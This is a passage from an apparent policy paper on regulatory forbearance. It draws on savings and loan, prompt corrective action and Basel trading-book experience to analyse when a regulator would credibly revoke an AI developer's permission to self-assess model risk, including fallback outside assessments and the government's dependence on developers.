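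Martynova and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has formally tested these predictions, but they point to a suggestive contrast. In 2009, American authorities tested whether large banks could survive a deeper recession and offered public capital to any that fell short. The harsh terms, including a 9 percent dividend and limits on executives' pay, gave banks a reason to raise money privately first. European supervisors ran a similar test in 2010 and found a shortfall of a few billion euros, while market estimates were around €300 billion. The Franco-Belgian bank Dexia reported a capital ratio above 10 percent in July 2011 and collapsed three months later. The American government also had more money to support its banks, so the contrast does not isolate the effect of a credible threat.

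### American savings and loans in the 1980s

Savings and loan institutions took deposits and lent the money as long-term, fixed-rate mortgages. When interest rates soared around 1980, they had to pay savers more than they earned from borrowers. *The Savings and Loan Crisis and Its Relationship to Banking*, by the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), reports that 415 of the 3,287 institutions were insolvent by the end of 1982, with assets of $220 billion. The FDIC insures deposits at American banks, but savings and loans had a separate insurance fund and regulator at the time.

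| Year | Insolvent at year-end | Failures during the year | Insurance fund's reserves ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1982 | 415 | 73 | 6.3 |
| 1983 | 515 | 51 | 6.4 |
| 1984 | 695 | 26 | 5.6 |
| 1985 | 705 | 54 | 4.6 |
| 1986 | 672 | 65 | −6.3 |
| 1987 | 672 | 59 | −13.7 |
| 1988 | 508 | 190 | −75.0 |

Failures fell while the number of insolvent institutions rose. In 1984, the regulator dealt with 26 failures and arranged 14 mergers to prevent others, leaving 695 insolvent institutions open at the end of the year. A national commission later estimated that closing the insolvent institutions in early 1983 would have cost about $25 billion. The crisis ultimately cost about $160 billion.

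The difference of $135 billion overstates the cost of delay alone and is better read as the combined cost of delay and looser rules. Some of the later losses probably came from institutions that were sound in 1982 or did not yet exist, because the rules let a newcomer with $2 million of capital build up $1.3 billion of assets within a year. The $25 billion is also a rough figure that assumes the institutions' debts exceeded their tangible assets by 10 percent.

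The regulator, the Federal Home Loan Bank Board, had several reasons to wait. The insurance fund had only a quarter of the money it needed to close the insolvent institutions. Many officials also believed that the losses existed only on paper and would disappear when interest rates fell. They were partly right, since rates did fall and the industry as a whole returned to profit in 1983. But by then the insolvent institutions had been losing money for years, and their number kept rising until 1985.

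The Bank Board was also short of staff who could enforce its rules. In 1984, it paid its examiners an average of $24,775, while the FDIC paid $32,505 and the Federal Reserve $37,900. It generally had no more than five enforcement lawyers, so it pursued only its strongest cases and compromised on the terms of its orders. As a result, it built up few legal precedents, which made later cases harder to bring.

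The Bank Board relaxed its capital rules rather than close the institutions that broke them. It lowered the minimum capital requirement from 5 percent of insured deposits to 4 percent in November 1980 and 3 percent in January 1982. It let institutions spread the loss from selling an asset over ten years and count the unrecognised part of the loss as an asset. It also let a sound institution that took over an insolvent one record the shortfall as "goodwill", an intangible asset, and write it off over up to 40 years. By the end of 1983, goodwill made up 67 percent of the industry's capital under the regulator's accounting rules.

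These changes affect the meaning of q. A regulator that does not want to punish a firm can formally keep its promise by changing the measure so that the firm no longer meets the conditions for punishment. The optimistic assessment then comes from the regulator. Counting only the cases in which an institution broke the current rules and escaped punishment would miss much of this forbearance.

*Does Going Easy on Distressed Banks Help the Macroeconomy?* compares states and finds that those with more forbearance initially had more lending and property activity, but then had larger falls in credit, property and output after forbearance ended in 1989. To separate the effect of forbearance from local economic conditions, the study uses differences in how far a particular type of bank charter had spread in the 1800s. It estimates that stricter policy could have avoided the recession of 1990 and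 1991. That is a lot to infer from differences between states, but an early gain followed by a later loss would help explain why officials with short terms find forbearance attractive.

### Governments that waited when other banks were weak

The savings and loan crisis was one episode in one country, but Brown and Dinç's *Too Many to Fail?* covers the ten largest banks in each of 21 emerging economies from 1994 to 2000. Governments took over or closed 40 of the 164 private banks, and other institutions bought 32. Outright closure was rare, since in 34 of the 40 cases the government took over the bank and kept running it.

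Brown and Dinç found that a government was more likely to take over or close a bank when the country's other banks had plenty of capital. They compared banks in similar condition and allowed for economic growth, inflation, financial crises, elections and the bank's size. The rate of takeover and closure was about 15 to 40 percent higher in a country at the 75th percentile for the health of other banks than in one at the 25th.

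This is what one would expect if regulators found it hard to act against many banks at once. The opposite result would also have been easy to explain, since a bank in a weak banking system is usually in a weak economy and should fail sooner. The effect was larger for banks with low capital or poor earnings, which most needed attention.

Tight budgets seem to have been part of the reason, since the effect was smaller in countries with a budget surplus or only a small deficit. A government short of money has more reason to wait, because it must pay for a takeover at once, while forbearance postpones the cost. Governments were also less likely to act in the second half of the electoral cycle, when voters might soon blame them for the failure.

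Governments often say they wait to act on failing banks to prevent panic. Brown and Dinç found no evidence that governments waited longer for banks that owed more to other banks, or for unrated banks, whose failure might reveal more bad news about other banks. But the test for links between banks was weak, because banks often lend to one another overnight and the study had only annual figures.

The study covers only takeovers and closures. A government that quietly lent to a bank, bought its bad loans or restricted its business would appear to have done nothing. The figures therefore support the conclusion that governments delayed their harshest measures when the banking system was weak, but not that they took no action at all.

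### Closures after 2008

American regulators closed many banks after the 2008 financial crisis. According to *Bank Regulation* (2011), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, 157 banks failed in 2010 alone. Most closures were orderly. The FDIC usually sold the failed bank to another bank, which took on all the deposits. Regulators almost always closed the bank on a Friday so that customers could use their accounts again on Monday.

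These closures contradict the idea that regulators never carry out a threat when doing so would cause economic harm. But the banks were mostly small. The 157 that failed in 2010 had combined assets of $93 billion, an average of about $600 million. Regulators instead used emergency powers to help some of the largest banks, because they feared what a failure would do to creditors and to confidence. This pattern fits both Acharya and Yorulmazer's argument that closing a bank does little economic harm when a healthy one can buy it, and the simpler explanation that a government is more afraid of closing a large bank.

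Even the small banks often closed late. Cole and White (2017), in *When time is not on our side*, studied 433 commercial banks that the FDIC closed between 2007 and 2014. They estimated that the banks would have closed 12 to 18 months earlier, on average, if regulators had closed each one when its capital fell below a stricter benchmark that properly accounted for loans whose borrowers had stopped paying. Closing them earlier could have saved as much as $18.5 billion, or 37 percent of the $49.8 billion that the closures cost.

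The $18.5 billion is an upper estimate, and it covers only banks that eventually failed. Under a stricter benchmark, regulators would also have closed some banks that were going to recover, and the cost of those closures has to be subtracted from the saving.

Delay may also have hurt the insurance fund far more than it weakened deterrence. A threat carried out a year late deters an owner nearly as much as a prompt one, provided the owner is sure it will be carried out. The fund, meanwhile, pays for whatever the bank loses during the extra year. The cost of forbearance therefore doesn't show how much it weakened the threat.

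### The case for waiting

The best evidence for both strictness and patience comes from *Supervising Failing Banks* (Correia, Luck and Verner, 2025), which uses confidential records of American bank examinations from 2000 to 2023. State and federal supervisors take turns examining many state-chartered banks, and the federal supervisors tend to be stricter. During the financial crisis, supervisors were soon too busy to look closely at banks that nobody had yet identified as troubled, so whichever supervisor had its turn early in the crisis shaped how strictly the bank was treated for the rest of it. Some banks therefore received stricter supervision more or less by chance.

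Those banks recognised more losses and paid out less in dividends. They were 3.2 percentage points more likely to fail during the crisis, a large difference given that only 3.4 percent of banks in the main sample failed. Supervisors closed them about a year sooner, and the insurance fund lost around 9 percent less relative to their assets. The average loss on a failed bank was about 23 percent of assets.

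Correia and colleagues also found that the banks under stricter supervision lent less. Some of the lost lending may not have been worth keeping, because weak banks often keep lending to borrowers who cannot repay to avoid admitting that the loans are bad. But lending fell in every category, including loans to businesses, which had lower default rates during the crisis. The banks also cut staff and branches. Correia and colleagues conclude that some temporary forbearance can be worthwhile in a crisis because it keeps credit flowing.

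The results show that some banks that survived under a lenient supervisor would have closed under a strict one. This counts in favor of patience if the banks recovered, because the strict supervisors then destroyed sound businesses, but against it if the banks gambled with insured deposits and the lenient supervisors were lucky that they won. Lower losses for the insurance fund do not show that strictness was better, because a supervisor can always reduce those losses by closing healthier banks.

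Closing a bank can also destroy value that no one recovers. Acharya and Yorulmazer cite a study of American bank failures between 1985 and 1988 that found that selling a failed bank to another bank preserved value that liquidation lost. In a crisis with few healthy buyers, a regulator's decision to wait for one may be sensible, but banks will expect the same patience next time.

Patience seems most defensible when the regulator restrains the bank in the meantime, for example by stopping dividends, limiting growth and making it recognise its losses. In the 1980s the Bank Board gave insolvent institutions time but let them grow and hide their losses. The savings and loan crisis is therefore stronger evidence against that policy than against patience in general.

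### Silicon Valley Bank and Credit Suisse

Silicon Valley Bank, which served technology start-ups, grew from the 37th largest American bank to the 16th. It put much of its new money into bonds that lost value when interest rates rose in 2022. Accounting rules let the bank ignore the loss as long as it planned to hold the bonds until they were repaid, according to a commentary in Notice & Comment, the blog of the *Yale Journal on Regulation*. In March 2023, depositors withdrew $42 billion in one day, and regulators closed the bank the next.

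The Federal Reserve's review of Silicon Valley Bank's failure, published in April 2023, found that supervisors had identified weaknesses at the bank but had not done enough to make it fix them. The bank had 31 open supervisory findings when it failed, about three times as many as similar banks. Instead of reducing its interest-rate risk, it had changed the assumptions in its models in ways that lowered the risk they reported. Supervisors had the power to press harder, but depositors withdrew their money before supervisors used it.

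After closing the bank, the government protected all its depositors, including those whose balances exceeded the insured limit. *Why Have Uninsured Depositors Become De Facto Insured?* (Ohlrogge, 2025) shows that this has been normal only since 2008. For many years before that, uninsured depositors usually lost money when a bank failed. Over the same period as the change, the cost of resolving failed banks rose. Ohlrogge puts the increase at $45 billion or more over fifteen years, of which only about $4 billion went to uninsured depositors. Regulators' earlier practice of routinely imposing painful losses on depositors is encouraging for anyone who wants credible threats, but the change since 2008 shows that a crisis can quickly end such a practice.

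Credit Suisse, a much larger bank, lost its depositors' confidence over several months. The Swiss authorities had a plan for winding it up, but in March 2023 they arranged for its rival UBS to buy it with public support. A Swiss parliamentary inquiry later criticised the supervisor, FINMA, for granting the bank relief from capital rules in 2017. Supervisors had also eased the rules for the savings and loans before they failed. The sale to UBS fits Acharya and Yorulmazer's model, in which a regulator sells a failing bank to a surviving one whenever it can.

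### How well prompt corrective action worked

After the savings and loan crisis, Congress tried to solve the commitment problem by reducing regulators' discretion. Some of the evidence came from the General Accounting Office (GAO), now the Government Accountability Office. Its report *Bank Supervision* found that regulators could and should have taken stronger action in 37 of 72 cases. Banks were more likely to improve when regulators used their strongest powers, although regulators may have chosen cases where they expected those powers to work. GAO proposed "tripwires", specific unsafe practices that would require a prompt and forceful response.

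The law that Congress passed in 1991 relied mainly on capital instead. Under its system of prompt corrective action, regulators must place each bank in one of five categories, from well capitalised to critically undercapitalised, and take increasingly severe steps as its category worsens. An undercapitalised bank must submit a plan for restoring its capital. Once a bank's tangible equity falls to 2 percent of its assets, the regulator normally has 90 days to put the bank into receivership. In terms of the inequality, Congress was trying to raise q close to 1 by requiring regulators to act.

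Bank failures fell from 180 in 1992 to 4 in 2004, but the economy was growing for most of that time, so little of the decline can be credited to the rule. The financial crisis was the rule's first real test, and the results were disappointing. Between the start of 2006 and September 2010, 569 banks fell into one of the three lowest categories. GAO found in 2011 that every one of them that failed caused a loss to the insurance fund. Relative to assets, the losses were about as large as those from failed banks that had never gone through the process.

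A bank's capital falls only when the bank admits its losses, usually after its loans, earnings or management have deteriorated. By the time the rule applied, many banks could not be saved. More than 80 percent of the banks that failed had been on a regulator's watch list, for an average of over a year. Regulators could have acted during that time, but often they did nothing or acted only in the last days before the rule applied or the bank failed.

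A bank's capital also depends partly on how it reports its own losses. Correia and colleagues found that banks often corrected their published figures just after an examination. These corrections could explain up to half of the fall in a failing bank's capital over its last five years. So even a rule that required action at a fixed capital level depended on an examiner who was willing to challenge the bank's figures. In a revised version of the study, Correia and colleagues describe closure decisions as resting on hard information that supervision partly produces. Only about a quarter of the banks that failed between 2000 and 2023 had first faced formal prompt corrective action.

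The central bank's inspector general was less critical of the regulators. Federal Reserve OIG (2011) concluded that they had implemented the rule appropriately, and attributed its limited effect to its reliance on capital and to how suddenly the economy declined. The two reviews are compatible. Regulators seem to have followed the rule once it applied but used their discretion poorly before then. If so, the rule reduced forbearance at the point where it applied, and the remaining forbearance moved to an earlier stage.

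The rule may also have had benefits that don't appear in the failure figures. Regulators told GAO that it made closures more orderly and encouraged banks to raise capital. A bank that raised capital to stay out of the lower categories would not be counted among the failures, just as the banks that repair themselves in Martynova and colleagues' model never require an intervention. Nobody knows how many banks raised capital for this reason. Of the 29 experts GAO surveyed, 23 thought Congress or the regulators should modify the rule. Their preferred changes were to take more account of a bank's risks, raise the capital thresholds and add another trigger.

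Kahn and Santos doubt that any rule can bind regulators in a severe crisis. They describe a cycle in which legislators ban one kind of rescue, regulators improvise another in the next crisis, and legislators then ban that too. They also show that the problem affects the kind of remedy Blum proposed, a minimum capital requirement that ignores reported risk. Once a bank has made its choices, the regulator would prefer to let it borrow more than the announced limit, because deposits and other short-term bank debt are useful to the economy. If banks expect this, they take less care and rescues become more likely.

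Regulators closed hundreds of small banks after 2008, which suggests a less gloomy conclusion for banks of that size. A mandatory trigger seems to work when the regulator can measure it early, the firm cannot easily manipulate it, and carrying out the threat does not cause a wider crisis. Prompt corrective action met the third condition for most of the banks that failed, but did badly on the first two.

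### How far the record applies to revocation

These episodes may not give a reliable value for q. In 1984, the Bank Board dealt with about 6 insolvent savings and loans for every 100 it left open. If q were that low, the threat of revocation would fall well short of deterring developers, because even the most favourable case in the earlier worked example needed a q above 20 percent.

But a regulator that closes a bank must pay insured depositors, find a buyer and perhaps calm other banks' customers. If it only withdraws the bank's permission to model its own risk, the bank stays open and no depositor needs paying, so a regulator might do that far more readily. The savings and loans were also an extreme case, in which the regulator lacked money and staff. Cole and White's sample is no better as a source for q. It contains only banks that closed, so it can show how late regulators acted but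 not how often they failed to act.

Other differences make revocation harder than closure. Insolvency is a legal condition with a numerical measure, and an insolvent bank may run out of cash whether or not the regulator acts. An optimistic risk model rarely creates such a deadline. The supervisor can repeatedly ask for improvements and wait for another year of data, with no run by depositors to force a decision. Although revocation is the milder penalty, the Basel Committee admitted that it had not proved a credible threat in practice.

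In the record of failing banks, regulators held back when many banks were in trouble at once, when acting would cost public money immediately, when an election was near, and when they could ease the measure instead of enforcing it. A developer judging whether a regulator would revoke its permission could learn more from whether these conditions hold than from the average rate at which regulators have closed banks.

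## Why bank supervisors found it hard to withdraw a model

Withdrawing approval for a bank's model could be a very heavy penalty for a bank with a large trading business, even if it seems mild compared with closing the bank, because the standardised approach might set a far higher capital requirement than the bank's own model. The Basel Committee's *Fundamental review of the trading book* (2013) acknowledges that such a gap could leave supervisors with no "credible option" of withdrawing approval from a model that performed poorly. The first version of the review, from May 2012, had already proposed approving models in smaller pieces and rewriting the standardised approach so that supervisors could fall back on it.

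### A penalty too heavy to use

A harsher penalty deters less if it makes supervisors much less willing to impose it. Suppose a bank would lose 20 if its supervisor withdrew its model, and the supervisor would do so one time in twenty. The bank's expected loss is 1. If the penalty were 5 and the supervisor would impose it half the time, the expected loss would be 2.5. These figures and the two other cases in the table are invented.

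| Loss from withdrawal | Chance that the supervisor imposes it | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.80 | 1.6 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 0.20 | 2.0 |
| 20 | 0.05 | 1.0 |

A larger loss for the bank strengthens the threat only if the chance that the supervisor carries it out falls by a smaller factor than the loss rises. Doubling the loss from 5 to 10 cuts that chance to two-fifths of what it was, so the threat weakens. A bank that stood to gain 2.2 from an optimistic model, and expected the supervisor to notice at once, would refrain from using it only if the loss were 5.

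A supervisor might hesitate to withdraw a model because the penalty is out of proportion to the fault. Suppose a bank's model gives a capital requirement of €1 billion, an accurate model would give €1.3 billion, and the formula that would replace the model gives €3 billion. The bank's requirement is €300 million too low, but withdrawing the model would force it to find another €2 billion or sell a large part of its positions. If the supervisor instead raises the multiplier from 3 to 4, the requirement rises by a third, to about €1.33 billion, which roughly corrects the error. A sensible supervisor would raise the multiplier, and a bank that expects this has little reason to fear withdrawal.

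The Basel Committee's *Explanatory note on the minimum capital requirements for market risk* (2019) adds that supervisors had trouble making banks switch to the formula quickly. A bank might build up €2 billion from several years' profits, but a supervisor that gave it that long would postpone most of the penalty and so weaken the deterrent.

Part of the gap came from the treatment of hedges, positions a bank takes so that gains on one offset losses on another. Suppose a bank owns €100 million of shares in one oil company and has bet against €100 million of shares in a similar one. If the two share prices have moved together lately, the bank's model might require only €4 million of capital. A formula that ignored the hedge and set capital at 8 percent of each position would require €16 million. The old models allowed such offsets almost without limit, while the old formula allowed only perfect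 or nearly perfect ones.

Neither figure is right. The two share prices may diverge in a crisis, and the Committee found that many of the offsets in banks' models had disappeared in this way after 2007. But the hedge works in most years. A supervisor who withdrew the model would have replaced a figure that was too low with one that was probably too high, which is hard to defend. The Committee's emergency reforms of 2009 didn't help much, because they concentrated on the models and left the 1996 formula unchanged.

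This diagnosis comes from the supervisors themselves, who had a reason to blame the rules for what may partly have been their own reluctance. Weber attributed the problem to the risk that banks would capture the supervisors who judged their models. If capture was the main cause, a smaller penalty would not make supervisors much more willing to act. Regulators could test this by reducing the penalty and seeing whether supervisors began to withdraw poor models.

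### Making withdrawal small enough to impose

The Committee's main remedy was to have supervisors grant permission separately for each trading desk, which it defined as a group of traders or accounts with a clear strategy, a budget, trading limits and a reporting line to senior management. The supervisor first assesses the bank as a whole. If the bank does not pass, the formula applies to all its trading positions. If it passes, it nominates the desks on which it wants to use its model, and each desk must pass its own tests. These include backtesting, which compares the desk's forecast losses with its actual losses, and profit-and-loss attribution, which checks whether the model includes the factors that drive the desk's results. A desk that fails moves to the formula, while the other desks keep the model.

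Suppose the bank with the €1 billion requirement has 20 equal desks, each of which needs €50 million of capital under the model and €150 million under the formula. Withdrawing the model from the whole bank raises its requirement by €2 billion, but withdrawing it from one desk raises the requirement by only €100 million. A supervisor can impose that smaller increase without worrying that the bank will fail. The penalty also grows with the extent of the understatement, since a bank that understates the risks of ten desks could lose the model on all ten.

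The Basel Committee's *Minimum capital requirements for market risk* (2016) made desk-level approval an international standard, with fixed thresholds for failing the tests. These thresholds reduce the supervisor's discretion, as Congress had tried to do for failing banks.

Desk-level approval also has weaknesses. The bank draws the boundaries between desks, with the supervisor's consent, so it may be able to put a badly modelled position on a desk large enough to hide it. The total requirement is the modelled figure for the approved desks plus the standardised figure for the rest, so a hedge between an approved desk and an expelled one no longer reduces the requirement. Expelling a desk that hedged several others could therefore cost much more than €100 million. A model may also track a desk's profits on ordinary days yet badly understate what the desk would lose in a crash, so passing the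 tests is limited evidence that the bank has assessed its risk honestly.

The Committee also wanted every bank to calculate the standardised requirement for each desk regularly, whether or not it used a model, and to publish the results. A supervisor considering withdrawal would then already have the replacement figure. Otherwise, the supervisor might have to decide before anyone knew how withdrawal would change the bank's capital requirement, and the bank might need months to work out the new one. Publication lets investors see in advance how much of a bank's apparent strength depends on its model, which should make a withdrawal less of a shock. It can also draw attention to a model that gives unusually low figures, although these may simply mean that the desk is hedging well.

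A better formula would narrow the gap between its capital requirement and that of the models. The new formula recognises more hedges, which lowers its requirement. The Committee set both the formula and the models to reflect a period of severe market stress. For the models, it also replaced VaR with expected shortfall, the average loss in the worst 2.5 percent of cases, and limited how far a bank could count on gains in one market to offset losses in another. These changes raise the models' requirement. The bank must calculate expected shortfall for all its risks together and for each class of risk separately, then average the combined figure with the sum of the separate ones. If the combined figure is €60 million and the separate ones add up to €100 million, the result is €80 million.

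The other part of the remedy was a minimum for the modelled requirement, tied to the formula. Such a minimum limits both how much a bank can gain from an optimistic model and how much it can lose if its model is withdrawn. The Committee had not yet decided on one in 2013. The main argument against it was that a bank already at the minimum gains nothing from improving its model. The Committee later adopted a minimum of 72.5 percent, but it applies to a bank's total across all risks, so the requirement for a single desk can still be well below that level.

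The Committee withdrew permission from all banks for one kind of product, securitisations, which bundle many loans into securities that banks can trade. These had caused heavy losses in the crisis. The 2009 reforms took most of them out of the models, and the 2016 standard took out the rest. This sort of withdrawal is much easier to carry out because no supervisor has to single out a bank. But it doesn't deter anyone, because a bank loses its model no matter how carefully it has used it.

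### What became of the reform

Banks worried that too many desks would fail. In 2016, Markets Media reported concern that many desks could have to use the costlier formula because approval procedures were unclear. The Committee had left the question of how to calibrate the profit-and-loss test for further study. In December 2017, its governing body postponed the start of the new rules from January 2019 to January 2022.

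The Committee then softened the consequences of a narrow failure. LexBlog's *BCBS consults on revisions to market risk disclosure requirements* (2019) describes a "traffic light" approach that ties a desk's capital requirement to its result in the profit-and-loss test. A desk that clearly passes keeps its model, and one that clearly fails must use the formula. A desk in between keeps its model but must hold some extra capital.

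Softening the rule could be either forbearance or an improvement. Under the original rule, the charge for a desk just over the threshold would have risen from €50 million to €150 million in the earlier example, perhaps because of one unlucky quarter. Supervisors would have been tempted to overlook such a result, and a smaller charge is easier to impose. The softer rule therefore makes the threat more credible if the thresholds stay where they are. If regulators also move the thresholds so that poor models pass, they are doing what the American savings and loan regulator did when it relaxed its capital rules.

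The banking industry has asked for easier thresholds too. In remarks carried by Mondo Visione in 2026, the International Swaps and Derivatives Association (ISDA), a trade body for banks and other users of derivatives, asked American regulators to make the profit-and-loss test less stringent. It said this and other changes would ensure "the continued viability of internal models".

In the United States, the desk-level system was still a proposal at the start of December 2026. Simpson Thacher's *Basel III Endgame Evolution* (2026) explains that under the March draft, banks would use the formula for market risk by default, and could use a model only with approval and only on desks where it was robust enough. Existing rules apply models across the whole bank, according to an April update from Simpson Thacher. The draft would also end the use of internal models for credit and operational risk,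 according to RegAlert's *Regulatory Capital Rule* (2026). This would again withdraw models from all banks at once, and American supervisors would have no permission left to revoke for those risks.

Portfolio's *Lazít a Fed* (2026) reports that Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, told a congressional committee on 1 December that she expected the final rules before the end of the year. The draft would cut the largest banks' capital requirements by about 5 percent, whereas a 2023 version, which the banks lobbied hard against, would have raised them by up to 20 percent. Such lobbying matters for deterrence because how much a bank loses when its model is withdrawn depends on the formula it must then use. If banks expect to get the formula relaxed later, they will take the threat of withdrawal less seriously now.

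Other jurisdictions have gone further. Forvis Mazars' *Basel III* reports that the Bank of England issued its final rules in January 2026 and that most of the European Union's version has been in force since 2025. However, the European Commission had postponed the EU's new market risk requirements to January 2027. Supervisors therefore have little record so far of withdrawing approval for individual trading desks' models, and it remains unclear whether they lacked a usable penalty or the will to use one.

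### When losing the model costs too little

American banks would still face much higher capital requirements if they lost their models under the 2026 draft. ISDA's *US Basel III Endgame Trading and Capital Markets Impact 2026 Update* (2026) uses figures from the eight largest and most interconnected American banks. It estimates that capital for market risk would rise by about 30 percent with the models that supervisors currently approve, and by about 89 percent if the formula applied to everything. Losing all their models would therefore raise the banks' requirement by about 45 percent (189 divided by 130). ISDA wants lower requirements, so it has an interest in finding large increases, and a total for eight banks is a weak guide to any one of them. But a 45 percent increase, which supervisors could impose one desk at a time, looks much more usable as a penalty than the threefold increase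 in the invented example.

For some desks, a model could save so little that the bank would rather give it up. Suppose a desk needs €150 million of capital under the formula and €50 million under the model, and the bank's shareholders expect a return of 10 percent a year. The model saves the bank €10 million a year. If its data, staff and tests cost €3 million a year, it is well worth keeping. But if a gentler formula lowers the standardised figure to €70 million, the model saves only €2 million a year, which is less than it costs. ISDA's warning about viability fits this reasoning, but it comes from a lobbyist and doesn't show how many banks have given up their models.

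The Committee foresaw that banks might choose between the model and the formula for each desk to get the lower figure. It said it expected them not to, and proposed that a desk that opted out of using a model should stay out for at least a year. This is a weak restraint, because the desks that remain under models will still tend to be those where the model lowers the figure most, either because the desk hedges well or because the model understates risk. Although supervisors would have fewer models to examine, they would have more reason to distrust each one.

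The threat of withdrawal does little to deter a bank that would willingly give up its model. Suppose that an accurate model requires €100 million of capital and an optimistic one €80 million, and that the supervisor always discovers the optimism after a year. The bank gains the use of €20 million for that year. If the supervisor then withdraws the model for three years, the bank must hold more capital in each of those years than an accurate model would require. The table shows how likely withdrawal must be to deter the bank, without discounting for delay. The last column adds a minimum requirement of 72.5 percent of the capital the formula requires, applied to these positions alone.

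| Requirement under the formula (€ million) | Extra capital over three years, added up (€ million) | Chance of withdrawal needed | Chance needed with the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 600 | 0.03 | No gain to deter |
| 130 | 90 | 0.22 | 0.06 |
| 105 | 15 | Above 1 | Above 1 |

Suppose the supervisor would never withdraw the model if the formula gave €300 million, would withdraw it half the time at €130 million, and would always withdraw it at €105 million. Without a minimum, only the formula that gives €130 million deters the bank, because the loss at €300 million is too large for the supervisor to impose and the loss at €105 million is too small to matter to the bank.

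The minimum instead reduces what the bank gains from optimism. If the formula gives €130 million, the bank can't go below about €94 million, so optimism frees only €6 million. If the formula gives €105 million, the minimum is about €76 million, which has no effect because it is below even the optimistic figure. If the formula gives €300 million, the minimum is €217.5 million. This removes the gain from optimism but also the gain from an accurate model, which is the objection the Committee had recorded in 2013. A minimum tied to the formula can therefore support a threat of withdrawal, but it can't make up for a formula that is far too harsh or too mild.

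### A fallback for AI developers

A regulator that revoked an AI developer's permission today would be in a worse position than bank supervisors were in 2012. The supervisors had a standard formula to fall back on, although it was too harsh, while an AI regulator has no standard fallback. Neither the regulator nor the developer could predict how severe the consequences of revocation would be, and the regulator would have good reason to fear that they would be too severe.

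The banking reforms suggest that regulators should set up an alternative to the developer's own assessment before threatening to impose it. An outside evaluator could test every major model while the developer still had its permission, just as banks calculate the standardised figure alongside their own. The regulator would then know how long such an assessment took and how far its results differed from the developer's. METR took 29 days to review an Anthropic risk report, which gives a rough idea of the time needed, though reviewing existing evidence is quicker than producing new evidence.

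How severe revocation was would depend largely on how long the outside assessment took. The hypothetical developer described earlier gains $2 billion from an optimistic assessment and has an even chance of being caught. Suppose that revocation would put its next eight releases through an outside assessment, and that each month's delay to a release costs it $500 million.

| Delay to each release | Total loss ($ billion) | Chance of revocation needed to deter |
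|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 4 | Above 1 |
| 3 months | 12 | Above 0.33 |
| 12 months | 48 | Above 0.08 |

If a regulator had too few testers, revocation would delay releases by a year, and the regulator might well not dare to impose it. More testers would make the threat easier to carry out. If they worked so fast that the developer had little to lose, the regulator could extend the revocation to more releases.

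The replacement must also be accurate enough to defend. The simplest fallback would be to treat every model above a certain size as dangerous. Like the bank formula of 1996, this would be too strict in many cases, and a regulator that knew this would hesitate to apply it. The bank formula also went twenty years without a thorough revision, but tests for AI models would need to be replaced often, since some of Anthropic's no longer detect any improvement from one model to the next.

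Dividing the permission by type of danger could help even before the replacement covered all of them. For example, after discovering the missing filters on Anthropic's contractor platforms, a regulator could have taken over the assessment of weapons risk and let the company keep assessing other dangers. The dangers could not always be separated cleanly, because weak monitoring or poor security inside a company affects its assessment of several at once, just as a hedge can connect several trading desks.

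A developer might also want to give up its permission to assess its own models. If the government's tests were quick and lenient, the company could save the cost of its own tests and tell customers that the government had checked its model. When a bank gives up its model, the supervisor can use a formula instead. An AI regulator would have to assess the developer's model without knowing it as well as the developer does, and that gap in knowledge was the reason for relying on self-assessment. To keep developers from giving up their permission, the regulator could charge them the full cost of outside assessments and require stricter safeguards from any developer that did not assess its own models.

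## When the regulator depends on the developer

A regulator with a workable fallback may still hesitate to revoke a permission if its government needs the developer. Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that governments depend on the AI companies they regulate for their operations and, in some cases, for investments and taxes. Each kind of dependence lowers the chance of revocation (q in the inequality) in a different way, so a remedy for one may not fix another.

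### What a government may need from a developer

The regulator may need the developer's knowledge. Public institutes in the United States and Britain have tested unreleased models mostly under voluntary agreements with the companies. If a regulator relies on such an agreement, a developer that has just lost its permission can refuse to show the regulator its next model. The regulator then loses its best source of information just as it takes over the assessment.

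American agencies have little power to demand information from developers. Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, notes that neither the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls, nor the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which evaluates models, has a mandate to compel reports of AI incidents or to take enforcement action based on them. In 2025 the government also shifted the Center's focus towards standards and innovation, and its evaluations towards demonstrable cyber, biological and chemical risks. A legal right to examine models, which the European Commission has, would stop a developer from retaliating by refusing access, but the regulator would still need staff able to use that right.

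Other parts of the state may be using the developer's model. They lose something only if revocation delays an upgrade or leads to restrictions on use, because revoking a self-assessment permission does not switch a model off. But a defence ministry that wants the next model on time can privately press the regulator to delay revocation. The conflict is probably sharpest in cyber security, because the model that would do the most harm if its developer had understated the risk is also the one the state's own defenders most want.

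A government may also be counting on the developer for economic growth. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an estimate by The Information, a news site, that Anthropic made agreements for computing power worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026. If revocation delayed the company's releases, chip makers, data centre builders and their lenders would also lose money. Those losses would be immediate, while the benefit of an honest assessment might come years later or never be visible. Governments short of money put off taking over failing banks for much the same reason.

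The last kind of dependence concerns rival countries. Suppose a country's best developer is six months ahead of the best foreign one, and its second-best developer is one month behind the leader. If revocation delays only the leader by three months, the second developer takes the lead and the country is still five months ahead. If the regulator has to delay both, the country's lead shrinks to three months. Revoking one developer's permission therefore shortens the country's lead by the length of the delay or the gap to the next domestic developer, whichever is smaller, so a government has less reason to fear revoking one permission than several. Rivalry can even be a reason to revoke, because a developer that has exaggerated the security of its model may let a foreign state steal it, which would eliminate the country's whole lead.

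The Trump administration has openly opposed new AI rules. President Trump revoked his predecessor's executive order on AI safety, and in February 2025 Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off. In July the White House published an action plan for winning what it called the race in AI. These statements are weaker evidence about revocation than they seem, because a government can dislike rules in general and still punish a particular company, as this administration did to Anthropic in 2026.

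### The Pentagon's break with Anthropic

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude, Anthropic's main model, in 2024, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. In July 2025, the Department of Defense (which now calls itself the Department of War) signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. It signed similar agreements with Google, OpenAI and xAI that summer, but Claude was the first frontier model the government approved for classified networks, as the law firm Mayer Brown (2026) notes.

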